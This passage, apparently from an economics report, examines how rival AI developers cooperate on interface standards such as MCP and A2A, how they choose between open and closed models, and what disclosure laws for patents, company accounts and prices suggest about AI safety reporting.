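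Without such a payment, the larger firm can veto a common standard, which needs everyone's consent. But a firm can build an adapter on its own, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro expect small firms to build adapters even in some cases where doing so leaves society worse off, because part of what the small firms gain is taken from the larger firm.

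*Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes compatibility as a choice between two kinds of competition. Firms can fight to make their own design the standard, or accept a common standard and compete on products that follow it. Firms may prefer different kinds, and either side can get its way.

### Copying one company's format

In March 2023 OpenAI released an API that let outside programs send requests to the model behind ChatGPT. A program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it, and receives a reply in a similar form. Many programmers wrote software for this format, and rivals began to accept it. DeepSeek's API uses it, Google made its Gemini models available through OpenAI's programming library in November 2024, and popular free programs for running open-weight models support it. Anthropic also accepts it, though it recommends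 this mainly for testing. A programmer can often try another company's model by changing a web address, an API key and the model's name.

These rivals built adapters without needing OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI would probably have had trouble stopping them, since the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface was fair use. The spread of the format is therefore good evidence that AI developers want compatibility, but not that they cooperate. OpenAI also kept control of the design. In March 2025 it introduced a newer interface and recommended it for new projects, and its rivals had to decide whether to copy that one too.

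### From one company's protocol to a common one

Rivals cooperated more over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's customer records. Anthropic developed it for its own teams and published it in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google did so the next month. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all used MCP by the end of 2025, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers. These are programs that make a tool or a data source available through the protocol.

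Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence, and A2A lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. Each agent publishes a structured "agent card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. In June 2025, Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that also oversees Linux.

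On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders. Anthropic contributed MCP. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for writing instructions that coding agents can find in a software project, and Block contributed goose, a program for running agents. The other top-tier members were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Cloudflare. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the foundation also accepted A2A, which more than 150 organisations backed.

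Members pay for the foundation, but they do not directly decide what goes into the protocols. Particle.news' launch summary, *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*, says that technical committees set each project's plans and that the projects keep control of their own design. A governing board sets overall priorities. In February 2026 the foundation appointed David Nalley of Amazon Web Services to chair the board (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Engineers have continued to change MCP substantially under this arrangement. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with the earlier standard. Servers no longer have to remember a connection from one request to the next, so a company can spread the work over many machines.

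The foundation grew from 146 members in February 2026 to 305 by October. Its members include Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group, although Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would not sell its services to companies under majority Chinese ownership. Anthropic is evidently willing to share a protocol with companies it will not supply with a model.

### Why rivals agreed

Before MCP, programmers had to write a separate connection for each combination of AI product and tool, so 5 products and 100 tools required 500 connections. With a common protocol, each product and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 105 implementations. All the AI companies save work, and their models become more useful as more tools are connected.

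None of them gave up much in return. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) observe in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that firms typically prefer to standardise the parts that complement their own technology and to leave room for differences where they have a technical edge. AI developers see their edge in their models, so they standardised the connections. In late 2024 no developer had so many connected tools that it would have lost a big advantage by sharing. In terms of the example, the firms were closer to having 50 users each than to having 80 and 20.

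They still had to choose whose protocol to use. Farrell and Simcoe model this choice much like that of the two friends with different favourite pubs. Suppose a common protocol is worth 10 to each firm, separate protocols are worth 4, and a firm whose own design wins gets another 8 from controlling it. The winner then gets 18 and the other firm gets 10, so the other firm may hold out in the hope of getting 18. If the owner hands the protocol to a neutral body, most of the 8 disappears and neither firm has much reason to hold out for its own design.

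The transfer also reassures companies that build on the protocol, because they no longer have to fear that Anthropic will change it to suit its own products. Amazon gave this as a reason for joining, and Cloudflare mentioned the fear of being locked in to one supplier. Both statements come from a press release, but they fit the companies' interests, since both companies rent out computing services and earn more when agents use more tools, whichever company made the agent.

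MCP links an agent to its tools and A2A links agents to each other, so the two standards did not have to compete and companies could adopt both. Farrell and Simcoe describe a similar result with Bluetooth, which began as a standard for home networks, lost that market to Wi-Fi and remained in use in headsets and keyboards.

These agreements are a real case of contribution, and Anthropic gave up control of its protocol, MCP. But they cover only the interface. Members do not have to reveal how capable their unreleased models are, agree on prices or release dates, or sell their models to anyone. The firms also had little to gain by cheating, unlike developers that have agreed to hold back. A company that departs from MCP mostly harms itself, since its products stop working with others' tools.

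### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding program that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. Its maker, Anysphere, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and others, and was already training a model with Cursor. The purchase was completed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*.

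Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposes ending it on 12 November, which gives the longest notice the contract allowed, and rules out supplying future models in the meantime. OpenAI says it cannot be confident that SpaceX will keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk bought the company and Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI had violated its terms of service. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after a change of owner, so it could not wait to see how SpaceX behaved.

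OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it was supplying a product that now belonged to a direct competitor. The research firm IDC takes this view in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), which describes access to models as having become a competitive weapon. Either motive could explain the decision, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more. OpenAI did not defect by the definition used here, since it used a contractual right. If its account is accurate, Musk's companies had defected earlier, and OpenAI responded as a player in a repeated game would, by refusing to deal with them again.

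An open specification does not guarantee access to a company's models, as Cursor's position shows. Cursor uses both MCP and AGENTS.md, and OpenAI cannot take either away, even though it created AGENTS.md. Cursor can also keep sending requests in OpenAI's format to any company that accepts them, but it has no right to use OpenAI's own models. According to IDC, programmers can still connect Cursor to the OpenAI models it supports through their own OpenAI accounts, so the decision removes Cursor's own supply but does not cut off every user.

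A developer that can withdraw access to its model can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. But a company that depends on a competitor's model has to expect that it may lose access because of their rivalry, and will probably want a model of its own, which adds another developer to the race.

### Switching and competition

Common interfaces make it cheaper to change supplier, because a customer no longer has to rewrite its connections to tools or the code that sends requests. It still has to rewrite the instructions it tuned to one model, test the new model on its own work and perhaps negotiate a contract. Suppose that changing supplier costs a customer 30 in total, and a cheaper model would save it 5 a month. The customer recovers that cost in six months. If common interfaces cut the cost to 20, it takes four months.

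Developers should compete harder on price and quality when customers can switch between them more easily, but the direct evidence for this is weak. The Agentic AI Foundation and others publish counts of servers, members and downloads, which measure how widely companies have adopted the protocols, not how often customers change models or how much money they save. Prices and quality were also changing quickly for other reasons. Farrell and Simcoe found little systematic evidence on the effects of different routes to compatibility, even in industries with a longer record.

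Developers can also respond by making other parts of their products harder to separate. IDC expects that OpenAI's decision will push companies to combine their models more tightly with the software that runs them as coding agents. If that happens, a customer changing suppliers could keep its MCP servers but would have to replace everything else.

Stronger competition helps customers, but it can make restraint harder to sustain. A developer that delays a model for safety tests loses more business if its customers can move to a rival in an afternoon. If easier switching raises the payoff from racing against a cautious rival from 3 to 4 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint lasts only if the chance of another round is at least two-thirds, instead of one half. Easier switching would instead encourage restraint if customers left developers with poor safety records, but they can do that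 only if they can see those records.

### From standards to safety

People who work together on a protocol get to know each other, so a body that already includes engineers from every major company might seem a natural place to discuss safety. The Agentic AI Foundation has partly become one. When it announced its 305 members in October, its director, Mazin Gilbert, listed the questions they were asking: how agents prove their identity, how anyone can verify what they did, and who is accountable when an agent acts for an organisation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). New members included AI governance companies and the US government's standards agency, NIST.

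This work could prevent real harm, but it deals with the security of products in use. A bank will not let agents make payments until these questions are answered, so companies that sell agents benefit from answering them. The foundation's stated aims do not cover how fast its members train more powerful models or how thoroughly they test them before release.

The larger step towards cooperation on safety, the White House accord of September 2026, does not seem to have come out of the standards work either. Of the six companies that signed it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were members of the foundation at its launch, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia were not. The accord also followed a summer of serious incidents, which gave the companies a strong reason to act whether or not they had worked together before. Personal contacts between engineers may have made agreement easier, but there is hardly any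 way to test this, because few leading developers remain outside the shared protocols for comparison and the incidents affected all of them at once.

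## Evidence from AI developers' choices between open and closed models

Companies that agreed on common protocols have made very different choices about publishing their models. The race model by Mladenovic and colleagues predicts that laggards will open their models and leaders will keep theirs closed. Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, took the same view in March 2024, when his own models were closed, saying that opening a leading model would probably be irrational and that laggards might do it to stir things up. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes this remark and another from August 2025, after Moonshot had opened its Kimi K2 model, in which Yang described openness as partly a conviction and partly a market strategy.

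### Who opened what

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The table gives each developer's best listed rank there in late November 2026, as reported in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026).

| Developer | Open weights | Closed | Arena rank | Reason given for its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma, a family of small models | Gemini 4, autumn 2026 | 1st in conversation | Gemma helps outsiders build AI responsibly |
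| Anthropic | None | All Claude models, most recently Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 1st in web development | Released weights have no guardrails |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025; Muse Glimmer, announced August 2026 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 4th in conversation | In 2024, that it does not sell access to models; in 2026, that Spark was unsuitable for open release |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 5th in web development | gpt-oss serves organisations that cannot afford or use closed models |
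| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 | 9th in web development | Free models create demand for computing |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025, and its later main models | None of its main models | 23rd in web development | Openness earns respect, and secrecy gives only a temporary advantage |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 and V2.5-Pro, 2026 | — | 30th in web development | — |
| Mistral | Large 4, November 2026 | Medium 3, May 2025 | Outside the top ten in both | Open models offer an alternative to an AI oligopoly |

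The prediction fits the top of the rankings well. The ten highest-ranked models for web development are all closed, and the highest-ranked Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 17th. Alibaba built its reputation on open models, but TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Qwen4-Max, the model that put the company in the top ten, as available only through an API.

Leading developers do release open models, but mostly smaller ones. Google trains Gemma partly on Gemini's answers, and Meta did the same with Glimmer and Spark, according to RedMonk. Such releases give strong rivals little help, so the prediction fits individual models better than companies.

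Some cases don't fit the pattern of leading developers keeping their models closed and trailing developers releasing theirs. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, although PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Amazon was behind for years and still kept its models closed. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that if he had spent billions building a model, he wouldn't give it away. A year later, Amazon released its first open-weight model, Ergo.

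The fit is also less impressive than it looks because Mladenovic and colleagues published their model in 2026, after developers had made most of these choices. A better test would be whether a developer that takes the lead with an open model makes its next model open or closed.

### What developers gain by opening

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure the gains. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Most of it came from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where they counted how many developers built on each model every month. They scored each model's weights, licence, data disclosure, technical documentation, ease of adaptation and ease of running as 0, 0.5 or 1, and averaged the six scores. Qwen3-8B got 0.92. DeepSeek's R1 got 0.42, mainly because it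 was hard to adapt and DeepSeek disclosed no data.

Jamison and Yu treat openness as a two-stage choice in which an owner decides how open a model will be and downstream developers then decide which model to build on. Their estimates for the second stage imply that openness attracts users to weak models and drives them away from strong ones. An owner can raise one of the six scores by half a point, for instance, by replacing a restrictive licence with a standard open one. For a model of median quality, an increase of that size raises use by about 39 per cent relative to the number of developers who choose none of these models. For the best model in the data, it lowers use by about 16 per cent. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run themselves, so people gain less from having the weights.

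A hundred more downstream developers are also associated with a rise of 0.05 in the next model's score on an intelligence index that runs from 0 to 1 and has a median of 0.17. That is a large effect, but the average model in this part of the data had only about 24 such developers, which corresponds to a rise of about 0.01. The estimate comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant.

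To work out what would make the observed choices worthwhile, Jamison and Yu assume that an owner opens a model until the gain from a little more openness equals its cost. The gain includes short-term benefits, such as selling services to new users, and the long-term benefit of a better next model. They estimate that short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs of openness, so most of the gain must be long-term. Only Alibaba shows a clear short-term gain. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

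The division between short and long term is the weakest part of the paper. Nobody can observe the cost of openness, so Jamison and Yu first assumed that each adopter is worth 2.5 to the owner and found the costs that best explain owners' choices if owners ignore the future. They then used those costs to re-estimate the value of an adopter and got 0.03. When they tried repeating the procedure until the assumed and estimated values agreed, the calculation became unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the estimates greatly, although the long-term share remained larger.

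The two kinds of gain are also hard to separate because both depend on how many users openness attracts. If owners open models for prestige or to please a government, the method can count those motives as expected long-term gains. The finding that openness attracts users mainly to weaker models rests on fewer assumptions and is more useful here. But it cannot explain why leaders close their models, because the data contain no closed models.

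Yang's account conflicts with the long-term mechanism. He said that opening Kimi's weights did not help improve the base model but did help Moonshot find customers, such as a start-up that adapts the model for legal work.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index. On this index, the best closed models led the best open models by an average of 8 points, or about four months, in September 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). On 1 September the actual gap was 5 points. Epoch had put the lag at about a year in late 2024, using individual tests, and at about three months in October 2025, using the index. The gap seems to have narrowed by 2025 and then stopped narrowing, though the change of method may explain part of the early narrowing.

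Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses a fixed version of a different index to compare models over time. For each open model, he counts the days since a closed model first scored at least as well. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) gives these results.

| Open model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
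| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The delay between open models and the frontier shows no steady trend, and Llama 3.1 looks much closer to the frontier than Epoch's early estimate suggests. The delay also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, but by 3 December, with no better open model available, it was 93 days behind. A figure taken just after a major open release will therefore understate the average delay.

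Rankings can make the gap between open and closed models look larger than it is. Kimi K3 is 22nd on Arena's conversation list, but it is 39 points behind Google's leading model, which would win about 56 per cent of votes between the two under the site's scoring formula. But on one index of practical tasks that RedMonk cites, Kimi K3 was tenth and Anthropic's Opus 5 led by a wide margin.

### Why Chinese developers give models away

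Most of the strongest open models in 2026 come from China, and Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations, two of which concern cost. DeepSeek reported spending only $294,000 on training R1, though this leaves out the much larger cost of the model R1 was built on. Chinese developers also have access to cheap capital, and some local governments pay 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of cloud computing for training. Both help explain how firms can afford to give models away, but a firm that trained a model cheaply could also sell it at a low price.

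Another explanation is prestige. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more a cultural choice than a commercial one. DeepSeek's R1 model later drew worldwide attention, and Kotasthane and colleagues argue that this attention made the Chinese government less inclined to restrict model weights. They found no evidence that the government had planned the release.

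Open models may also be a way to take revenue from American companies. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, beats Claude Fable 5 on a web-page design test. Its list price is $4.40 per million output tokens (the units of text that models produce), against $50 for Fable 5. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $40, perhaps in response to such competition or because of lower costs. The evidence on customers' choices is also mixed. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories produced 73 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, in the week to 3 December. American models, however, had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter.

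The remaining explanation is that companies release free models to help sell something else. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says the models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba rents out. Its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. This explanation is consistent with the short-term gain that Jamison and Yu found only for Alibaba. It explains much less about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no comparable cloud business.

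Kotasthane and colleagues reject the idea that Chinese firms open their models because American export controls leave them too few chips to serve users. They point out that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and releases the most models. This is a good argument about Alibaba, but a small company might still open a model because it lacks chips.

Companies' own explanations are weak evidence, since they tend to change with their position. Yang's changed after Moonshot opened its models, and Meta's changed when it closed one. The order of events doesn't settle much either, because each company could have been copying a successful rival, protecting itself against falling prices or following plans it already had. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* credits R1 with prompting open releases by Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive,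 Sam Altman, said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and it released gpt-oss in August.

### Are developers releasing less?

Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that developers are becoming less open with their models. Meta made Muse Spark a closed model, and Alibaba increasingly offered models through its API first or exclusively. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Alderson notes that DeepSeek, by contrast, made its terms more permissive. RedMonk adds that Moonshot tightened its terms again for K3, and that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of a version with 2.4 trillion parameters. Meta's delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights grew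 from none to 96 days, and it never published the weights of its largest Llama 4 model.

Later releases don't fully fit this account. Moonshot and Mistral published the weights of major new models in November, and Amazon did the same in December. Developers still release strong models, but they keep more control over the largest ones. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

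The Chinese government may soon influence these choices directly. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI models that are trained on sensitive data and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The commerce ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source exports, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Developers must register exports of the covered models in the meantime, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. Kotasthane and colleagues had expected restrictions to begin around late 2028.

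If the final rules keep the threshold of 2 trillion parameters and it is strictly enforced, they could provide the test missing from the release record. Models just above and just below the threshold would face different rules for reasons unrelated to their developers' motives.

### What kind of cooperation followed

Other developers reuse open models on a large scale. Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 models built on Qwen by November 2026. Its summer report, described in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones. Many developers had compressed the Chinese models, converted their format or fitted them to particular chips. Nvidia and AMD published more new models than anyone else, largely versions tuned for their own processors. Like Intel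 with Linux, they improve free software that helps sell their hardware.

Counts of adapted models exaggerate how much those models are used. About 86 per cent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, and 1.5 per cent account for over 99 per cent of all downloads.

Chinese developers also reuse each other's methods. Moonshot built Kimi K2 on a design close to DeepSeek's V3, which let it spend its effort elsewhere. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares the system to a study group whose members never meet but build on each other's published work. By the definition used here, this is contribution, but there is no agreement to enforce, so a company can stop contributing at any time. Competing developers have rarely trained a major model together.

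Rival developers cooperated more deliberately on politics. In July 2026 the White House raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. According to RedMonk, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies signed it within the week, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Mozilla reports that the US government then decided against a ban. Defending their freedom to use and publish models required no sacrifice from the signatories.

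Some of the catching up may not depend on openness. In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers, which it can collect through an API. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. RedMonk calls such accusations unsubstantiated, but Kotasthane and colleagues note that K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. If the accusations are true, Moonshot took what Anthropic had chosen not to share and then released much of it to everyone. RedMonk says fear of distillation is one reason American developers are increasingly reluctant to publish weights.

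These releases are even harder to connect with restraint. In the race models, a leader's caution depends on its lead over the nearest rival, which is usually another closed developer. Mozilla's list for 1 September put closed models in the top four places and open ones in the next four. Open models matter more to an agreement among all the closed leaders. If those leaders paused together, open models, which are about four months behind, would catch up in roughly that time if their developers kept up their pace. But open developers would also slow down if they advance mainly by copying the leaders. Release dates are not enough to tell which would happen, because the leaders have never paused.

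## Evidence from disclosure laws in other industries

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish, so researchers can't learn from their record how rivals respond when the law requires disclosure. Governments have forced companies in other industries to reveal inventions, accounts and prices. In the best cases, researchers could compare the companies affected with others that were exempt or became subject to the law later.

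### Inventions

Before 2000, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. It never published applications that failed. Under the American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999, the office began to publish most applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the idea, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

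Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European office had always published applications at 18 months, so the law changed the rules only for the American patents. Later patents cite related earlier ones, so citations give a rough measure of how knowledge spreads. If citations to the American patents rose more than citations to their European counterparts, the researchers would attribute the difference to the law.

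| Measure | Change for American patents relative to their European twins |
|---|---|
| Citations in the first five years after publication | +5.7% |
| Citations in the first ten years after publication | +14.7% |
| Time from application to the first few citations | −25% to −29% |
| Overlap with a typical later patent in the same field | +12% |
| Overlap with the most similar later patents | −2.1% |

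The last two rows suggest that inventors borrowed more from loosely related work and duplicated each other less. Research spending also rose. Companies lost more secrecy in fields where patent examiners were much slower. For each 16 months of secrecy lost, a listed company's research spending rose by about 4 per cent relative to less affected companies. Hegde and colleagues calculate that the government would have had to raise its research tax credit from 20 to 26 per cent to get the same effect.

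The main doubt is why a second publication mattered so much when anyone could already read the European twins. Hegde and colleagues answer that inventors rarely search foreign patent offices. They found larger effects on citations when they used Japanese twins, which are published in Japanese, and very little effect on inventions that an international office had already published in one easily searched place. Their answer is good, but other results are less solid. Citations in the first three years fell, perhaps because the count for older patents starts when the office grants them, which is when patents usually attract attention. The drop in duplication disappears when the researchers compare the patents' text instead of their technical categories. The law also let applicants keep their inventions secret if they gave up foreign protection, and 8.6 per cent of successful applicants did so.

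Earlier publication also helped companies make deals. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that after the law took effect, biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner. Licensing is close to contribution, since one company uses another's invention by agreement.

Some companies lose from disclosure despite the average gain. A company benefits when it can read its rivals' inventions and loses part of its head start when they can read its own. *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) examines this balance. Researchers who separated the two effects found that innovation rose at companies whose rivals revealed more under the law, and fell at companies whose own inventions became more visible. Each company would therefore like its rivals to publish while it does not. A rule that binds them all can overcome this, much as copyleft does for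 companies that share code.

### Company accounts

European law requires companies with limited liability to publish their financial statements, along with a report on their risks, research and strategy. Countries may let smaller companies publish only a shortened balance sheet, and the size threshold varies by country. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses these differences to compare industries across countries. In an industry made up mostly of medium-sized firms, for example, many firms must publish full reports in a country with a low threshold, but few must in a country with a high one. The paper measures the share of firms that must report in full by applying each country's threshold to the same Europe-wide distribution of company sizes, so that a country's own economic growth doesn't distort the measure.

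When another 10 per cent of an industry's firms have to report, the share of firms that innovate falls by about 5 per cent of its usual level, for example from 40 in every 100 firms to 38. The average firm also spends less on innovation, but the industry's total spending does not fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spend more.

Firms forced to publish their accounts innovated less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers innovated more. Accounts show which markets are profitable, though not how a product works, and Breuer and colleagues think that large competitors use this information to move into small firms' niches.

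Germany provided a second test, because it hardly enforced the reporting rule until 2007 and the rule covered only firms with limited liability. Innovation fell in local markets where such firms were common, relative to markets where they were rarer. Total spending fell there too, mainly in niche markets with just one or two firms, where few other firms could benefit from the disclosures.

The results are not easy to interpret. The largest European firms always have to report, so the shift towards them may come from the rule's exemption for small firms, not from any general advantage of size. The main data also come from a survey that counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, whether or not it is valuable. Breuer and colleagues do not claim to know whether society was worse off.

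Patent applicants may have fared better because they got legal protection in return for disclosure. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to the invention, and the 1999 law let owners claim royalties from anyone who used it between publication and grant. A firm that publishes its accounts cannot stop rivals from entering the market those accounts describe. Reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, but not enough to make up for what they lost.

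### Prices

After Denmark's competition authority published concrete suppliers' prices, those prices rose 15 to 20 per cent. The disclosure let suppliers see whether they were undercutting each other, but it revealed no technology or profitable niche.

Suppose two suppliers each earn 50 a quarter by charging a high price. If one secretly offers discounts, it earns 90 a quarter until its rival notices, after which a price war leaves each earning 20 a quarter. If the rival takes a year to notice, the discounter gains 160 and then loses 30 in every quarter of the war, so it comes out ahead unless the war lasts at least six quarters. If published prices expose it after one quarter, it gains only 40 and is worse off by the second quarter of the war. Faster detection has the same effect here as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, except that customers pay for the cooperation through higher prices.

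The most detailed evidence comes from the city of Aarhus, where Albaek and colleagues followed four plants that made up most of the local market. Prices rose by 20 to 25 per cent between the authority's first publication of figures in April 1994 and its next in early July. At the start of that period, some plants' prices were up to 30 per cent away from the average. By the end, the largest discounts had gone and all prices were within about 4 per cent of the average. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants had few close rivals to watch.

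That regional pattern fits the explanation well, but the study had no proper comparison group. The authority refused to share its earlier data with the researchers, and they had no prices from regions where it published nothing.

In *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco (2018) studied a 2012 rule in Chile that required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website within 15 minutes of changing them. The government introduced the rule around Santiago in March and extended it to the rest of the country in stages until July, so stations that had not yet joined served as a comparison. Luco found that stations' margins rose by about 9 per cent on average.

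Drivers could use the website too, which should have pushed margins down. Luco therefore used smartphone app data on where drivers searched for prices. Margins rose least, and sometimes fell, in areas where drivers searched a lot, and these areas tended to be richer. Poorer drivers paid most of the cost of a policy meant partly to help them find cheap petrol. The study's main weakness is that the stations joined in only four groups, which makes it hard to judge whether a difference arose by chance. The comparison was also brief, because the last group joined three months after the first.

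Publishing prices doesn't always help sellers. Luco cites research on Italian motorways, where signs showing the prices at nearby stations cut margins by 20 per cent, and on Israeli supermarkets, where prices fell some months after shops had to post them online. Motorway signs reach drivers who wouldn't look up prices on a website. In Perth, Australia, petrol stations had to tell the authorities their prices a day in advance, and they took twelve years to learn to use the system to collude effectively.

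Taking information away from sellers can also weaken competition. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) studied a petrol market where competition weakened after one firm lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices following an antitrust settlement. They argue that losing this data in effect committed the firm to its own prices, which led to higher margins. This complicates the rule that sellers collude more when they have more information, at least when only some of them have it.

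### Cartels and talk to investors

In the petrol and concrete cases, the government published the information. Companies can also use ordinary financial reporting to signal to each other. *Is the Cost of Transparency in Financial Markets Corporate Collusion?* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2020) describes a 2008 investor call in which the head of the truck-rental company U-Haul complained that its main competitor, Avis Budget, had not followed U-Haul's price rise. The US Federal Trade Commission later accused U-Haul of inviting its rival to collude.

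Their main study, *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (2020), tests whether such signalling is common. Since 1993 many countries have passed leniency laws, which make secret agreements riskier by sparing cartel members who give prosecutors key evidence. According to HKUST (2022), Žaldokas's university, the study covers listed American companies from 1994 to 2012, and the researchers measured how far each industry's foreign trading partners had adopted such laws. As the risk rose, companies revealed more about their customers, contracts and products. Marx (2019), who discussed the paper at a Federal Trade Commission conference, adds that companies talked more about products on calls with investors and less often asked regulators to keep sales contracts confidential. Companies that changed their disclosures were more profitable afterwards.

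The researchers conclude that some companies had replaced secret agreements with public hints. But nobody observed the agreements, and higher profits could have other causes. Also, the law made cartels riskier but did not require disclosure.

Mandatory disclosure may even break cartels up. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Greater Disclosure Harms Cartels* (2015) describes research finding that international cartels ended sooner when their members had to report their finances more transparently. The researchers say transparency gives members more incentive to cheat on each other. The two findings are compatible if it matters who chooses what is disclosed. Companies that volunteer details can pick the ones that help them coordinate, whereas a reporting rule may reveal facts that set them against each other. Research on cartels can also only cover those that came to light, which may have been the least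 stable.

### What an AI rule would resemble

These laws required companies to publish either what they knew, which made them easier to imitate, or what they did, which made it easier to see when they stopped cooperating. A duty to reveal training methods or code would resemble the patent law. A duty to report when a large training run starts, or whether a developer finished its safety tests before release, would resemble the Danish price reports. The two effects can overlap. Company accounts recorded what a firm earned, and rivals could use that information to decide where to compete. A safety report could also help rivals if it described a promising capability in enough detail for them to pursue it.

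Restraint depends on firms being able to see each other's conduct, so the Danish rule is the better model for an AI rule, although it failed at its own aim. It named individual firms and drew on their invoices. According to Albaek and colleagues, the concrete makers' trade association could not have run such a system, partly because a member that gave secret discounts would have had a reason to misreport its prices. A developer that secretly cut its safety testing would have the same reason to misreport, and there would be no invoices for an inspector to check.

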